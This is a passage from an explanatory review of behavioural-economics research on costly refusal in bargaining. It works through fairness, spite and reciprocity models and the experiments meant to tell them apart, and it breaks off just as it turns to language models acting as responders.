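Limited foresight explains offers much better than it explains refusals. In a one-shot game, the responder has no later rounds to consider. In a shrinking game, she could refuse by mistake if she didn't notice how little would be left. But players in the Oslo and Copenhagen experiment could see a table of the discount rates throughout, and they played ten times. If their refusals at a loss had been oversights, they should have become rarer with practice. The refusal rate did fall by about 1.7 percentage points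 per game in the three-round game, where nearly every refusal led to a disadvantageous counteroffer, but it showed no reliable decline in either of the two-round games. Some of the refusals were probably errors that experience corrected, but others were not.

*An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* also used both explanations to account for its results. The players had unequal discount factors and learned from one game to the next. A model of short-sighted self-interest predicted fairly well whether an opening proposal would be above or below the final agreement in the previous game. To predict the size of the difference, the researchers had to add a bias towards refusing inequitable offers.

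### Disagreement about what is fair

People can also fail to agree because each expects the other to give way. Crawford describes experiments from the late 1970s and early 1980s in which Alvin Roth and his collaborators let people bargain freely until a deadline. Each pair divided 100 lottery tickets, and each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of winning a prize. One player's prize was typically $5 and the other's $20.

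When the players knew only their own prizes, almost all of them agreed on 50 tickets each. When both knew both prizes, they had two plausible standards of fairness: split the tickets equally, or give the $5 player 80 tickets so that each would win $4 on average. Agreements averaged about halfway between the two and varied much more. Across the experiments, between 8% and 33% of pairs failed to agree. Pairs failed most often when both players knew enough to apply more than one standard, or when they were unsure what the other knew.

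In 1985 Roth proposed that such failures are a kind of miscoordination. Each player insists on the standard that suits her and hopes the other will yield, and sometimes neither does. This can happen even if neither player is spiteful or bad at arithmetic. Miscoordination explains why a bargainer would hold out for more, but not why she would turn down 30 points and then ask for 12.5.

### Refusals on eBay

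In all these experiments, the researchers chose the sums and knew what each player would lose by refusing. Buyers and sellers in a real market usually don't know what the other would lose. In *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, Backus, Blake and colleagues (2020) examined more than 88 million listings on eBay's Best Offer platform, where a seller posts a price and invites buyers to propose a lower one. Buyers and sellers bargained back and forth in more than 25 million of these listings.

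Backus and colleagues found that most of the bargaining sequences ended in disagreement or delayed agreement, whereas Rubinstein's model predicts immediate agreement. Because each side has private information, very little of this need be costly refusal, even though it looks like refusal on a far larger scale than in the laboratory.

A seller who lists a camera at $200 and refuses an offer of $120 could have one of several reasons. She may value the camera at $150, so selling it for $120 would make her worse off. She may value it at $100 but expect another buyer to pay $160 next week. She may be willing to take $120 but refuse it to seem less eager, hoping this buyer will raise his offer. Or she may find $120 insulting and prefer not to sell at that price. The record of the bargaining is the same in each case, and only the last is clearly a costly refusal.

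Private information can also make delay rational. A seller who is keen to sell loses more by waiting than one who doesn't mind keeping the camera, so the buyer can treat a seller's willingness to wait as evidence that she is less keen. She couldn't credibly convey this in words. When bargainers learn about each other this way, some walk away from deals that would have benefited both. Economists who allow for incomplete information can therefore explain both late agreements and failures to agree without assuming that anyone cares about fairness.

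Some of the eBay evidence is harder to explain in this way. Backus and colleagues found that bargainers with more power and better alternatives got better results, as standard theory predicts. But they also found three patterns that don't follow from existing models. People answered concessions with concessions, some pairs bargained for a while and then failed to agree, and people preferred to make and accept offers halfway between the last two. If the seller asks $200 and the buyer offers $120, for example, the preferred next offer is $160.

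This norm differs from dividing the gains from trade equally. The midpoint depends on the prices the two sides have named, so a buyer who opens at $100 moves it to $150 without changing what the camera is worth to anyone. If the seller would accept $140 and the buyer would pay up to $220, an equal division of the gains would put the price at $180. People who refuse an offer because it falls on the wrong side of the midpoint may be enforcing a norm about how to bargain, even when the offer would give them more than half of the gains. To show that such a refusal left the refuser worse off, a researcher would need to know what she thought the item was worth and what she expected to get from somebody else.

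## 1993 to 2000: preferences that make refusal rational

A bargainer who turns down 30 points and then asks for 12.5 is acting irrationally only if points are all she wants. Between 1993 and 2000, economists proposed several utility functions in which she also wants, for example, a smaller gap between the players or revenge for an unkind offer. These models kept most of game theory, including the assumption that players choose whatever gives them the most utility, but in them refusing money can give a player more utility than accepting it.

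To compare the models, suppose the proposer divides a sum of 1, offering the responder *s* < 1/2 and keeping 1 − *s*. Refusing gives the responder zero utility, so her minimum acceptable offer is the one at which accepting also gives her zero utility.

### Disliking unequal shares

Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed in 1999 that some people dislike inequality in both directions, but generally dislike being behind more than being ahead. If a player gets *x* and the other player gets *y*, her utility is

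*U* = *x* − α max(*y* − *x*, 0) − β max(*x* − *y*, 0)

Here α is the utility she loses for each dollar she is behind, and β is the utility she loses for each dollar she is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1 and no larger than α.

A responder who accepts *s* ends up 1 − 2*s* behind the proposer, so her utility is *s* − α(1 − 2*s*). This is at least zero if

*s* ≥ α / (1 + 2α)

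With α = 1, she refuses anything under a third. As α rises, her minimum approaches one half but never reaches it. She accepts any offer of half or more, because β is less than 1 and removing the inequality would mean giving up her own larger share. The model therefore can't explain the few responders who refuse more than half.

Fehr and Schmidt chose a distribution of α to match the results of ultimatum experiments. The last two columns of this table show what it implies for a proposer who cares only about money:

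| α | Share of responders | Minimum acceptable offer | Responders who would accept that offer | Proposer's average earnings from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | Any positive amount | 30% | About 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 1/4 | 60% | 0.45 |
| 1 | 30% | 1/3 | 90% | 0.60 |
| 4 | 10% | 4/9 | 100% | 0.56 |

He should offer a third, which is close to the offers that earned Slovak proposers the most when the sum was 1,500 crowns.

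*ERC* (Bolton and Ockenfels, 2000) develops a similar model in which people care about their own payoff and their relative standing. Fehr and Schmidt, commenting on a 1997 version, note that its players compare themselves with the group's average payoff, not with each other player separately. In larger groups, a person below the average can improve her relative position by taking money from anyone, so the model doesn't explain why contributors to a group project punish the person who doesn't contribute rather than each other. Fehr and Schmidt also object that the 1997 version almost rules out offers of exactly half, which are usually the most common.

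### Disliking the other player's gain

A spiteful responder can be described even more simply. Suppose her utility is *x* − σ*y*, where σ is between 0 and 1 and measures how much she values each dollar the other player loses. Accepting *s* gives her *s* − σ(1 − *s*), so she accepts if

*s* ≥ σ / (1 + σ)

With σ = 0.5, she refuses anything under a third, just like the inequity-averse responder with α = 1.

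The match holds for any value of α. When a player is behind, Fehr and Schmidt's utility function is *x* − α(*y* − *x*), or (1 + α)*x* − α*y*. Dividing it by 1 + α doesn't change her choices and gives *x* − [α/(1 + α)]*y*, which is the spiteful utility function with σ = α/(1 + α). For example, α = 4 corresponds to σ = 0.8, and both responders reject offers below four ninths. For every inequity-averse responder, there is a spiteful responder who gives the same answer to every offer under one half. Both also accept anything larger, so more ultimatum data would not help to tell them apart.

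Spiteful and inequity-averse people do differ when they are not behind. Suppose two people have $10 each, and one can pay $1 to destroy $3 of the other's money, which would leave her with $9 and the other person with $7. If she is spiteful with σ = 0.5, her utility rises from 10 − 5 = 5 to 9 − 3.5 = 5.5. If she is inequity-averse, her utility falls from 10 to 9 − 2β, so she loses at least 1. With β = 0.6, the highest value in Fehr and Schmidt's distribution, she loses 2.2. α has no effect here because she is never behind.

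Fehr and Schmidt assume that β can't be negative, which excludes people who enjoy being ahead. They believe such people exist but argue that including them would have virtually no effect on outcomes in the games they study. In the ultimatum game, a responder's answers to low offers depend only on α, so the assumption is a reasonable simplification for predicting refusals. For the same reason, the model's success with ultimatum data is no evidence against spite. A spiteful person with σ = 0.5 makes exactly the same choices as someone with α = 1 and β = −1.

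### Spite that depends on the opponent

The simple spite model is hard to reconcile with offers as well as refusals. Levine showed this in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments* (1998), using the last of the ten rounds in the 1991 study of four cities. He rescaled the sums to $10 and grouped the proposers' demands. About 28% of proposers demanded roughly $5 for themselves, 52% about $6 and 20% about $7 or more. Responders accepted all the $5 demands, 82% of the $6 demands and 65% of the highest ones.

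Proposers and responders came from the same population, so they should have been equally spiteful on average. Levine divided this population into three groups, one for each level of demand. To get an acceptance rate of 65% for the $7 demands, he needed the middle group to be indifferent between accepting $3 and refusing it. If the level of spite, σ, is fixed, that means 3 − 7σ = 0, so σ is 3/7. But proposers that spiteful would get an average utility of 3.71 from demanding $7 and 3.43 from demanding $6, so the middle group should have demanded $7. It actually demanded $6, so people seemed more spiteful when they refused offers than when they made them.

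Levine's solution was to let a player's attitude depend on what she believes about her opponent. In his model, the weight she puts on the opponent's money is

(*a* + λ*a*′) / (1 + λ)

Her own coefficient *a* is positive if she is altruistic and negative if she is spiteful. Her estimate of the opponent's coefficient is *a*′, and λ measures how much that estimate matters to her. If λ is 0, the weight is fixed and the simple model describes a spiteful player, with σ = −*a*.

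Several sets of values fit the data, and Levine chose λ = 0.45, with *a* = −0.22 for the middle group and −0.9 for the spiteful group. With these values, a responder in the middle group puts a weight of about −0.22 on an average opponent's money. If the proposer demands $7, she learns that he belongs to the spiteful group, and the weight drops to −0.43. About half of that negative weight is therefore a reaction to the kind of person who would make such an offer.

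Levine's model also implies that people would differ in the pay-to-destroy choice. Against an average opponent, someone in the middle group would value the opponent's $3 loss at about $0.65, so they wouldn't pay $1 to cause it. Someone in the spiteful group, a fifth of the population, would value it at about $2.06 and would pay.

### Punishing an unkind choice

In Levine's model, a low offer is evidence of the proposer's bad character. Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, had instead modelled people who respond to how kindly they think someone is treating them. Rabin's measure of kindness compares what a player gives another with the midpoint between the highest and lowest payoffs he could have given her without waste. Giving her less than the midpoint is unkind.

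In Rabin's model, a player's utility is her own money plus *k*(1 + *k*′), where *k* is the other player's kindness to her and *k*′ is her kindness to him. When *k* is negative, she gains by being unkind in return. Since *k* depends on what she believes about the other player's choice, the same amounts of money can give her different utility when her beliefs differ. Rabin shows that no utility function defined only over the players' actions could capture these preferences.

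Rabin's model covers only games in which two players choose at the same time, so he did not solve the ultimatum game itself. He did analyse a close relative, in which a seller names a price while the buyer names the highest price she would pay. This resembles an ultimatum game under the strategy method. Suppose the surplus from a sale is *S*, and the seller charges exactly the most that the buyer will pay, leaving her a share *s* of the surplus. Rabin's formulas then give her a utility of

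*sS* − (1 − *s*)/2

The first term is her monetary gain, and the second is her resentment at the seller's unkindness. If she refuses to buy, she is as unkind to him as she can be (*k*′ = −1), so the resentment term disappears and her utility is zero. She therefore buys only if her share is at least 1/(1 + 2*S*).

With a surplus of 1, she again insists on a third, but with a surplus of 10, she settles for about 5%. Only the direction of this change is meaningful, because Rabin did not say how many dollars make up a unit of money in the model. Her minimum share falls because the loss from unkind treatment has an upper limit, while the money she gives up by refusing a given share keeps growing with the surplus. In the models of inequity aversion and simple spite above, the minimum share is the same for $10 and $10,000, so Rabin's model better fits the falling refusal rates in Slovakia and Meghalaya.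 Levine acknowledges that his linear utility function would be unsuitable for large stakes.

Fehr and Schmidt point out a weakness in Rabin's model when it is applied to games in which one player moves first. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. When the players move in turn, Rabin's model allows an equilibrium in which the second player cooperates even after the first has defected, which people almost never do. Other economists soon extended his idea to sequential games in ways that avoid this prediction.

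### Computers and proposers without a choice

The models make different predictions if the proposer isn't responsible for a low offer. Suppose a computer picks the split at random, but a person in the proposer's role still receives the other share. Inequity aversion predicts the same refusals as before, because the gap between the two shares is the same. So does simple spite, because the proposer still stands to gain. In Rabin's model a person who had no choice can't be kind or unkind, so the responder accepts any positive amount.

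Levine's prediction falls in between. A random offer reveals nothing about the proposer, so the responder treats him as an average person. With Levine's parameter values, a responder in the middle group would accept 18% or more of the sum, compared with 30% or more from a proposer she knows to be spiteful. A responder in the spiteful group would still refuse anything under about 41%.

A similar comparison applies if the proposer makes the choice but the rules don't let him offer more than $2 out of $10. Offering $2 when the only alternative is $0 even counts as kind in Rabin's model. This table gives the predictions for an offer of $2, together with the choice to pay $1 to destroy $3 when both people start with the same amount:

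| Model | Proposer freely offers $2 | Computer picks $2 at random | $2 is the most he can offer | Pays $1 to destroy $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion, α = 1 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | No |
| Simple spite, σ = 0.5 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Yes |
| Levine, middle group | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts | No |
| Levine, spiteful group | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Yes |
| Rabin | Refuses if stakes are low | Accepts | Accepts | No, if unprovoked |

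If the computer is itself the opponent and nobody receives its share, all these models predict that the responder will accept any positive offer, because there is no other person's money to resent and nobody has treated her unkindly. A refusal would have to come from something else, such as a mistake or a habit of treating the computer as a person.

Levine suggests a further variation, in which a third participant receives any money the players don't get. A responder who is spiteful towards everyone would then accept every positive offer, because refusing would give the whole sum to the third participant. A responder with a grudge against the proposer might still refuse. Experimenters began testing several of these predictions in 1995.

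### What a fitted parameter means

The main objection to fitting such parameters is that they can describe refusals without explaining them. If every responder can have her own α, a researcher can match almost any pattern of refusing offers under one half. A good fit is then only weak evidence that people dislike inequality.

Fehr and Schmidt reply by applying the distribution they chose for bargaining to other games. In one, several responders face the same proposer, and one of those who accept is picked at random to receive the offer. An inequity-averse responder has no reason to refuse if somebody else will accept, because refusing won't prevent the inequality. With five responders, the distribution implies an 83% chance that at least one will accept any offer, and the model then predicts an offer of zero. In an experiment that Güth, Marchand and Rullière published in 1997, 71% of responders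 were willing to accept zero by the fifth and final round, though offers still averaged 15%.

This result fits inequity aversion, but it would also fit simple spite. A spiteful responder can't keep the money from the proposer either, so she may as well try to get some of it herself. Fehr and Schmidt also apply their distribution to games in which people contribute to a common fund, and again find rough agreement. They call the whole exercise a crude test and recommend running several games with the same people to see whether a person's α in one game predicts her behaviour in another.

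Levine held most of his ultimatum estimates fixed and applied them to a game in which two players take turns choosing whether to claim most of a growing sum or let it grow. He estimated one remaining parameter from the last move and used the model to predict the earlier ones. On average, players' choices cost them about 1.5 cents per game compared with the best choice under his model, and 14.5 cents under a model with selfish players. This is stronger evidence for his model than a fit to the ultimatum data alone. The model was less accurate for a game in which players contribute to a common fund. It predicted that people would give everything or nothing, but most contributors gave only part of what they had.

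Successful predictions don't show what α measures. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that responders demand more when a person chose the offer than when it was set at random, so α can't measure only a dislike of unequal outcomes. They argue that α can also reflect a wish to punish bad intentions, because people usually judge intentions by how unequal an offer is. On this view, α should stay the same across games in which people choose their offers deliberately.

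Under that defence, the model can still predict behaviour, but α no longer identifies a motive. An α of 1 means that a responder refuses offers under a third of the total, whether from dislike of inequality, spite or resentment. Researchers have since estimated similar parameters for language models, and the same caution applies there.

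## 1995 to 2025: experiments that separate fairness from spite

More data on low offers can't separate the motives for refusing them, so experimenters have tried two other approaches. In one, they remove part of the game, such as the proposer's freedom to choose or the responder's power to hurt the proposer, and see whether people still refuse. In the other, they have the same people play several games to see whether those who refuse low offers are fair to others when they control the money.

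### Offers that nobody chose

In 1995 Sally Blount compared offers chosen by a person with offers drawn at random. Responders demanded less when the split was random, although the other player would still get the rest of the money. Neither inequity aversion nor simple spite predicts that difference.

Intentions therefore matter, but some people refuse a low offer even when nobody intended it. Rabin's model can't explain these refusals, which Ohmura and Yamagishi (2005) studied with 46 Japanese students in *Why Do People Reject Unintended Inequity?*

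In a 2003 brain-imaging study, Sanfey and colleagues used computers as the proposers themselves. *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability* reports that people refuse low offers significantly less often when they believe they are playing against a computer. Unlike in Blount's experiment, nobody collects the other share, so all the models from the 1990s predict that the responder will accept, and the finding can't help to choose among them. It does count against the idea that most refusals are mistakes, because people should make mistakes about as often against a computer as against a person.

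### The same offer with a different alternative

In 2003, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher published a more precise test of intentions, in which the proposer chose between two splits. One always gave the proposer 8 and the responder 2, and they varied the other. As Aleksanyan and colleagues recount, responders refused the 2 more often when the proposer could have offered an even split than when his only alternative was to keep 2 and give away 8.

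In both cases, accepting gives the responder 2 and the proposer 8. Inequity aversion and simple spite depend only on those amounts, so neither can explain the difference. The responder must also care about what the proposer could have offered instead.

Rabin's definition of kindness doesn't explain the difference either. An offer of 2 is below the midpoint between 2 and 5 and below the midpoint between 2 and 8, so it counts as unkind in both games. Responders seem to care how much the proposer would have had to give up to be kinder. A proposer who passes up an even split is insisting on more than half, while one who passes up the chance to keep 2 and give away 8 is only declining to come out far behind.

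Levine's model explains this better because its responders treat an offer as evidence of the proposer's character. Most people would keep 8 if the only alternative were to keep 2, so that choice reveals little about a proposer. Keeping 8 when he could have kept 5 reveals more.

### Refusing without hurting the proposer

In an impunity game, the responder can turn down her share, but the proposer keeps his share whatever she does. If he offers $2 out of $10 and she refuses, she gets nothing and he still gets $8, so the gap between them grows from $6 to $8. A responder who is spiteful, dislikes inequality, or wants to punish an unkind act gains nothing by refusing, so she should take the $2.

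Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues found that many people refuse unfair offers even in an impunity game, where refusing forfeits the responder's share but not the proposer's. In the experiments described in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (2009), 30–40% of responders did so, compared with 60–70% in the ultimatum game. The impunity game's rejection rate was similar in a private version, where responders could not show the proposer their anger by refusing. The researchers concluded that anger or moral disgust can lead people to disregard the immediate consequences of their actions. They argued that a person who reliably behaves this way keeps her integrity and, in the long run, earns a reputation for it.

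Other experiments have found far fewer refusals in impunity games. In *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023) noted two ways earlier comparisons could be misleading. Proposers who know which game they are in make more unfair offers in the impunity game, so responders may come to expect them. If experimenters avoid this by programming the offers in advance, responders may doubt that a real proposer will gain or lose anything.

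Buskens and colleagues solved both problems by telling only the responders which game they were playing. They ran ten sessions with 14 to 18 people each, half of them proposers, and everyone played 48 games with changing partners. The proposer could offer either an even split or an 80:20 split in his own favour, and he knew that a refusal had a 50% chance of costing him his share. Unfair offers were therefore about equally common in the two games, and they all came from real people.

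Responders refused 33.3% of the 80:20 offers in the ultimatum game and 6.5% in the impunity game. Yet they reported more anger at unfair offers in the impunity game, although it averaged only 1.56 on a scale from 0 to 4. If anger alone drove refusals, they should have refused more often there. Facial recordings showed that unfair offers made some people frown, but frowning didn't predict refusal.

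The 2009 and 2023 results are hard to reconcile. Responders refused about half as often in the impunity game as in the ultimatum game in the 2009 experiments, but only about a fifth as often in the 2023 experiment. Yamagishi and his colleagues had suggested that an earlier study found few refusals because its instructions didn't use the words "accept" and "reject". Buskens and colleagues did use those words and still found few refusals. But their responders switched between the games in blocks of twelve, which may have made it unusually obvious that refusing in one of them was futile. A person who meets a stingy proposer once might refuse more readily than someone making the same choice for the thirtieth time.

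The studies agree that people refuse more often when refusing costs the proposer money. *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes* also reports this difference. Wanting to affect the proposer's payoff therefore explains a substantial part of costly refusal, and most of it by the 2023 figures. It doesn't seem to explain all of it, but the size of the remainder is uncertain. In *Rejection of unfair offers can be driven by negative emotions*, people refused some unfair offers even in private, where they had no reputation to protect, and refused more in public.

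Anger could still play a part in the ultimatum game, since negative reciprocity may well feel like anger to the person acting on it. The 2023 experiment shows that angry people mostly don't give up money unless doing so hurts the person they are angry with. It can't show whether they want to restore equality, punish the proposer or simply see him lose, because an impunity game removes all three reasons to refuse at once.

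### What refusers do when they control the money

Many economists and biologists have argued for "strong reciprocity", the idea that people reward kindness and punish unkindness out of a single preference for fairness. If people refuse low offers because of this preference, they should also treat others fairly. Yamagishi, Horita and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence of strong reciprocity*, tested this by having people play the ultimatum game, the dictator game, a prisoner's dilemma and a trust game, in which one player can repay another's trust. They found no correlation between refusing unfair offers and behaving well towards others in the other games. From participants' questionnaire answers, they concluded that people refuse in order to avoid having an inferior status imposed on them.

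A correlation of zero may mean that refusing is unrelated to fairness, or that some refusers are unusually fair and others unusually selfish, so that the two groups cancel out. Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014), in *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, found the second pattern in two large samples in Spain. One was a representative sample of 754 adults in one city, interviewed at home, and the other was 623 first-year university students. Everyone divided €20 as a dictator and said which offers out of €20 they would accept in an ultimatum game. One participant in ten received real payment.

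The researchers counted someone as a refuser only if she turned down every unequal offer, including €8 out of €20. The last three columns of this table show what these strict refusers did as dictators:

| Sample | People | Refused every unequal offer | Gave nothing | Gave half | Gave another amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City adults | 754 | 45% | 17% | 70% | 13% |
| Students | 623 | 19% | 15% | 72% | 13% |

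Most strict refusers split the money evenly when, as dictators, they could have kept it all, but a minority (roughly 58 adults and 18 students) kept everything. Dictators who gave nothing were about as likely to be strict refusers as those who gave half, and significantly more likely than those who gave something but less than half. The relation between giving and refusing is therefore U-shaped, and a simple correlation would miss it.

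Brañas-Garza and colleagues call the combination of refusing positive offers and giving nothing an unequivocal symptom of competitive spite. A purely selfish person would accept any positive offer, so the combination rules out pure selfishness, but it doesn't rule out inequity aversion. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a dictator gives nothing if β is below one half, however much she hates being behind. For example, someone with α = 3 and β = 0.3 refuses €8 out of €20, because being €4 behind lowers her utility by 12 and the money raises it by only 8. As a dictator she keeps all €20, because that gives her a utility of 14 and an even split gives her 10.

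A spiteful person would make the same two choices if she valued each euro the proposer lost at more than 67 cents. Someone who feels no duty to share but resents stingy treatment would also make them. The experiment shows that some refusers don't apply to themselves the standard they enforce on others. An experimenter could show that these refusers want others to lose for its own sake only by giving them a chance to hurt someone who is neither ahead of them nor unkind.

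### Punishing on behalf of a stranger

A third-party punishment game comes closer to this. An observer watches a dictator divide money with somebody else and can then pay to reduce the dictator's earnings. The observer was not harmed, so if she pays, it is probably because she objects to how the dictator behaved.

Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment*, used this game to sort refusers. Their participants were 453 non-student residents of the Tokyo suburbs. The sum was 1,500 yen, about $14, and an offer of 500 yen or less counted as unfair. Each yen an observer spent took four yen from the dictator. The researchers also combined people's choices in several other games, including the dictator game, into one score for how well they treated others, which averaged zero across the whole sample.

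| Refused an unfair offer to themselves | Paid to punish unfairness to a stranger | People | Average score for treating others well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 144 | 0.35 |
| Yes | No | 119 | −0.33 |
| No | Yes | 61 | 0.53 |
| No | No | 129 | −0.29 |

The last score can be calculated from the averages the researchers give for larger groups. The 263 people who refused at least one unfair offer scored about the same on average as the 190 who refused none, which repeats the 2012 result. A difference appears only when the refusers are divided by whether they would pay on a stranger's behalf in the third-party game.

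Yamagishi and colleagues call the 144 people altruistic punishers and the 119 people spiteful punishers. The second label is doubtful if spite means valuing another's loss for its own sake. A responder who refuses 300 yen out of 1,500 takes 1,200 yen from the proposer, or four yen for each yen she gives up. The same person could have reduced a dictator's earnings at the same rate in the third-party game. Someone who values other people's losses enough to refuse 300 yen should have been willing to pay there too. The 119 people paid nothing, so unless they refused only the very lowest offers, they seem to have refused because they themselves would get less than the proposer.

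They also don't look especially malicious in the other games. Their average score of −0.33 is close to the −0.29 of people who neither refused nor punished, though they expressed a stronger preference than the altruistic punishers for exploiting a cooperative partner in a prisoner's dilemma. Yamagishi and colleagues think such people see bargaining as a contest for status, an explanation that fits the data better than a general taste for harm.

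The researchers also scanned their participants and found that the left caudate nucleus, a brain region involved in reward, was slightly larger in the group of 119 than in the group of 144. They suggest that only spiteful refusers expect pleasure from refusing. This is a large inference from a difference in volume that was barely significant with each of three brain atlases (*p* between 0.035 and 0.044). The researchers acknowledge that nobody has shown that a larger caudate nucleus is more active when people punish.

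Evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that refusing unfair offers and being kind are separate traits. Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues (2016), in *Is costly punishment altruistic?*, found that people with a record of extraordinary altruism refused no more unfair offers than ordinary people did, contrary to the researchers' prediction. People who described themselves as altruistic did refuse more, but the extraordinary altruists did not rate themselves as more altruistic than the comparison group did.

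### Whether people refuse because it is right

Someone may split money evenly in a dictator game because she dislikes unequal outcomes or because she thinks sharing is right. Refusing a low offer in the ultimatum game can also reflect either a dislike of inequality or a moral belief. Capraro (2018), in *Social versus Moral preferences in the Ultimatum Game*, first checked whether people see the game in moral terms. He asked a group of Americans what offer was morally right and what minimum was morally right to accept. Half the sum was the answer in 92% of 177 responses about the offer and 72% of 176 responses about the minimum.

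His main experiment tested whether such beliefs affect what people do. The 575 participants played both roles in an ultimatum game over 10 cents. Between the two roles, each chose how to pay themselves and two other people. One option gave all three people 13 cents, and the other gave the chooser 15 cents, the second person 23 and the third 13. For some participants, Capraro labelled the equal option "nice" and the other "not nice", and for the rest he swapped the labels.

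People who want to do the right thing should follow the label, choosing the equal option in one version and the larger total in the other. If they also refuse low offers on moral grounds, those who choose the larger total should have a higher average minimum acceptable offer in the version that calls that choice nice. Their average was 34% in that version and 35% in the other. People who chose the equal option had higher minimums in both versions, at 38% and 41%. Capraro concluded that a dislike of inequality explains high minimums and that morality has little to do with them.

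This conclusion depends on sorting people correctly, and the sorting looks rough. In Capraro's model, anyone who picks the larger total when it is labelled "not nice" is purely self-interested. Such a person should accept any positive offer, yet this group insisted on at least 35% on average. The group must have included many people with other motives, who could easily have hidden a modest moral effect. The stakes may also have been too small to reveal much, since 35% of the sum was 3.5 cents. Capraro points out that his design can't separate inequity aversion from spite. A spiteful person would also choose 13 cents for everyone, giving up 2 cents to keep 10 from somebody else.

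Two studies that Capraro reviews suggest that morality plays some role. In 2016 Kimbrough and Vostroknutov found that people who follow rules in an unrelated task refuse more low offers. When Eriksson and colleagues called refusal "payoff reduction" in a 2017 study, people refused less often and judged it more harshly. Refusing has the same consequences under either name, so a preference about outcomes can't explain the change.

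A recent model combines the two kinds of motive. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) starts from Fehr and Schmidt's utility function and adds a parameter κ, between 0 and 1, for how much a person cares about what would happen if everybody acted as she does. She chooses an offer and the minimum she would accept before she knows whether she will propose or respond. If her minimum is higher than her offer, two people like her would never reach a deal, and a moral person dislikes that.

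Suppose her minimum is no higher than her offer, so that two people like her would always agree. Moral reasoning then doesn't count against refusing, but her actual earnings get a weight of only 1 − κ. If she values money in proportion to its amount, accepting a share *s* below one half is worth (1 − κ)*s* − α(1 − 2*s*) to her, so she accepts if

*s* ≥ α / (1 − κ + 2α)

If α is zero, the minimum is zero however moral the responder is. If α is 0.5, the minimum is a quarter for a responder with no moral concern (κ = 0) and a third for one with κ = 0.5. These values match the paper's main results, that a positive degree of spite is necessary and sufficient for refusing positive offers and that morality raises the minimum when spite is small.

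Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe explain that "spite" in their setting is equivalent to an aversion to being behind, so their result isn't evidence for malice over a dislike of inequality. The amplifying effect of morality also depends on their choice of utility function, in which κ reduces the weight on a person's own money but not the weight on being behind. If κ reduced both equally, moral concern would leave the minimum in this example unchanged.

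Still, the model can account for both groups in the Spanish data. Someone with strong moral concern and a little spite shares generously and refuses low offers, while someone with a lot of spite and moderate moral concern gives nothing and also refuses low offers. When the researchers estimated three types of people from another experiment, two refused positive offers. One of these gave nothing as a dictator and the other gave a substantial share. The predicted minimum acceptable offers were well below those Brañas-Garza and colleagues observed, so the model reproduces the pattern but not the amounts.

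### Regret and haste as rival explanations

Aleksanyan and colleagues argue that their regret account, in which the responder refuses only if she has less to regret than the proposer, also explains some apparent evidence that responders care about intentions. If the proposer offers 2 out of 10 when he could have offered 5, a responder who refuses loses 2, while he loses the 5 he would have kept from an even split, so she has less to regret. If his only alternative was to keep 2 and give away 8, he loses only 2, no more than she does, so refusing is pointless. The account thus reproduces the finding of Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher without assuming that the responder judges the proposer's intentions.

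The two explanations make different predictions when the responder is richer than the proposer. The regret account predicts that she will refuse more often, even when his only alternative was to give away 8, because she can better afford to lose the offer. If she is judging his intentions, she has no more reason to refuse than before, and perhaps less, since a poorer proposer can hardly be expected to give away most of the money. Aleksanyan and colleagues suggested this experiment but did not run it.

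The 2023 experiment by Buskens and colleagues gives some reason to doubt the regret account. Proposers learned only their total points, after all 48 games, and the responders knew this. Refusing therefore could not lead a proposer to offer more, yet responders still refused a third of the unfair offers in the ultimatum game. The regret account can explain this only if people refuse out of a habit that benefits them in other situations.

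A second rival explanation is that people refuse in haste and would accept if they thought about it. Capraro's review describes a 2011 experiment by Grimm and Mengel in which responders refused fewer low offers when they had to wait before answering. In 2013 Sutter and colleagues found that responders refused more under time pressure. *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* links refusal to intuitive thinking and acceptance to deliberate thinking.

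These results make it likely that refusing is often a quick reaction, but they don't show that refusing is a mistake. A delay might give someone time to notice what she is about to lose, or it might weaken her anger or her wish to see the proposer lose. Capraro cites evidence that time pressure strengthens both inequity aversion and spite, so we can't tell from the timing of a refusal which of them caused it. Poor control of negative emotion doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. In *I'm Worth More than That*, Dunn, Makarova and colleagues (2010) found that people with a positive disposition refused more unfair offers, and suggested that such people think they deserve better.

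### Several motives behind the same refusal

Brain studies have produced a similar conflict. Some suggest that people need self-control to accept a low offer, because they must overcome an urge to punish, while others suggest that they need it to refuse, because they must resist the money. Brañas-Garza and colleagues think that both could be right about different people. If one small study happens to include mostly refusers who enforce a fairness norm and another mostly competitive ones, the two may reach opposite conclusions about why people refuse.

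The experiments since 1995 firmly support the claim that people refuse the same offer from several different motives, but they don't establish how common each motive is. In the Spanish samples, about 70% of strict refusers shared equally as dictators. In Tokyo, 55% of the people who refused at least one unfair offer also paid to punish unfairness towards a stranger. These percentages come from different tests and definitions of a refuser, and Brañas-Garza and colleagues expect the mixture of motives to vary considerably between societies. Researchers use the word "spite" more often than the evidence for spite in the strict sense justifies, because most of the people they call spiteful could equally well be resentful or unwilling to come second.

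## Since 2022: the lowest offers language models accept

People refuse low offers, and researchers disagree about why. With language models in the responder's role, researchers first had to find out whether the models refuse at all. The lowest offer accepted ranges from almost nothing to half the sum, depending on the model, and it can vary widely for the same model when the sum or the players change.

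### The first trials

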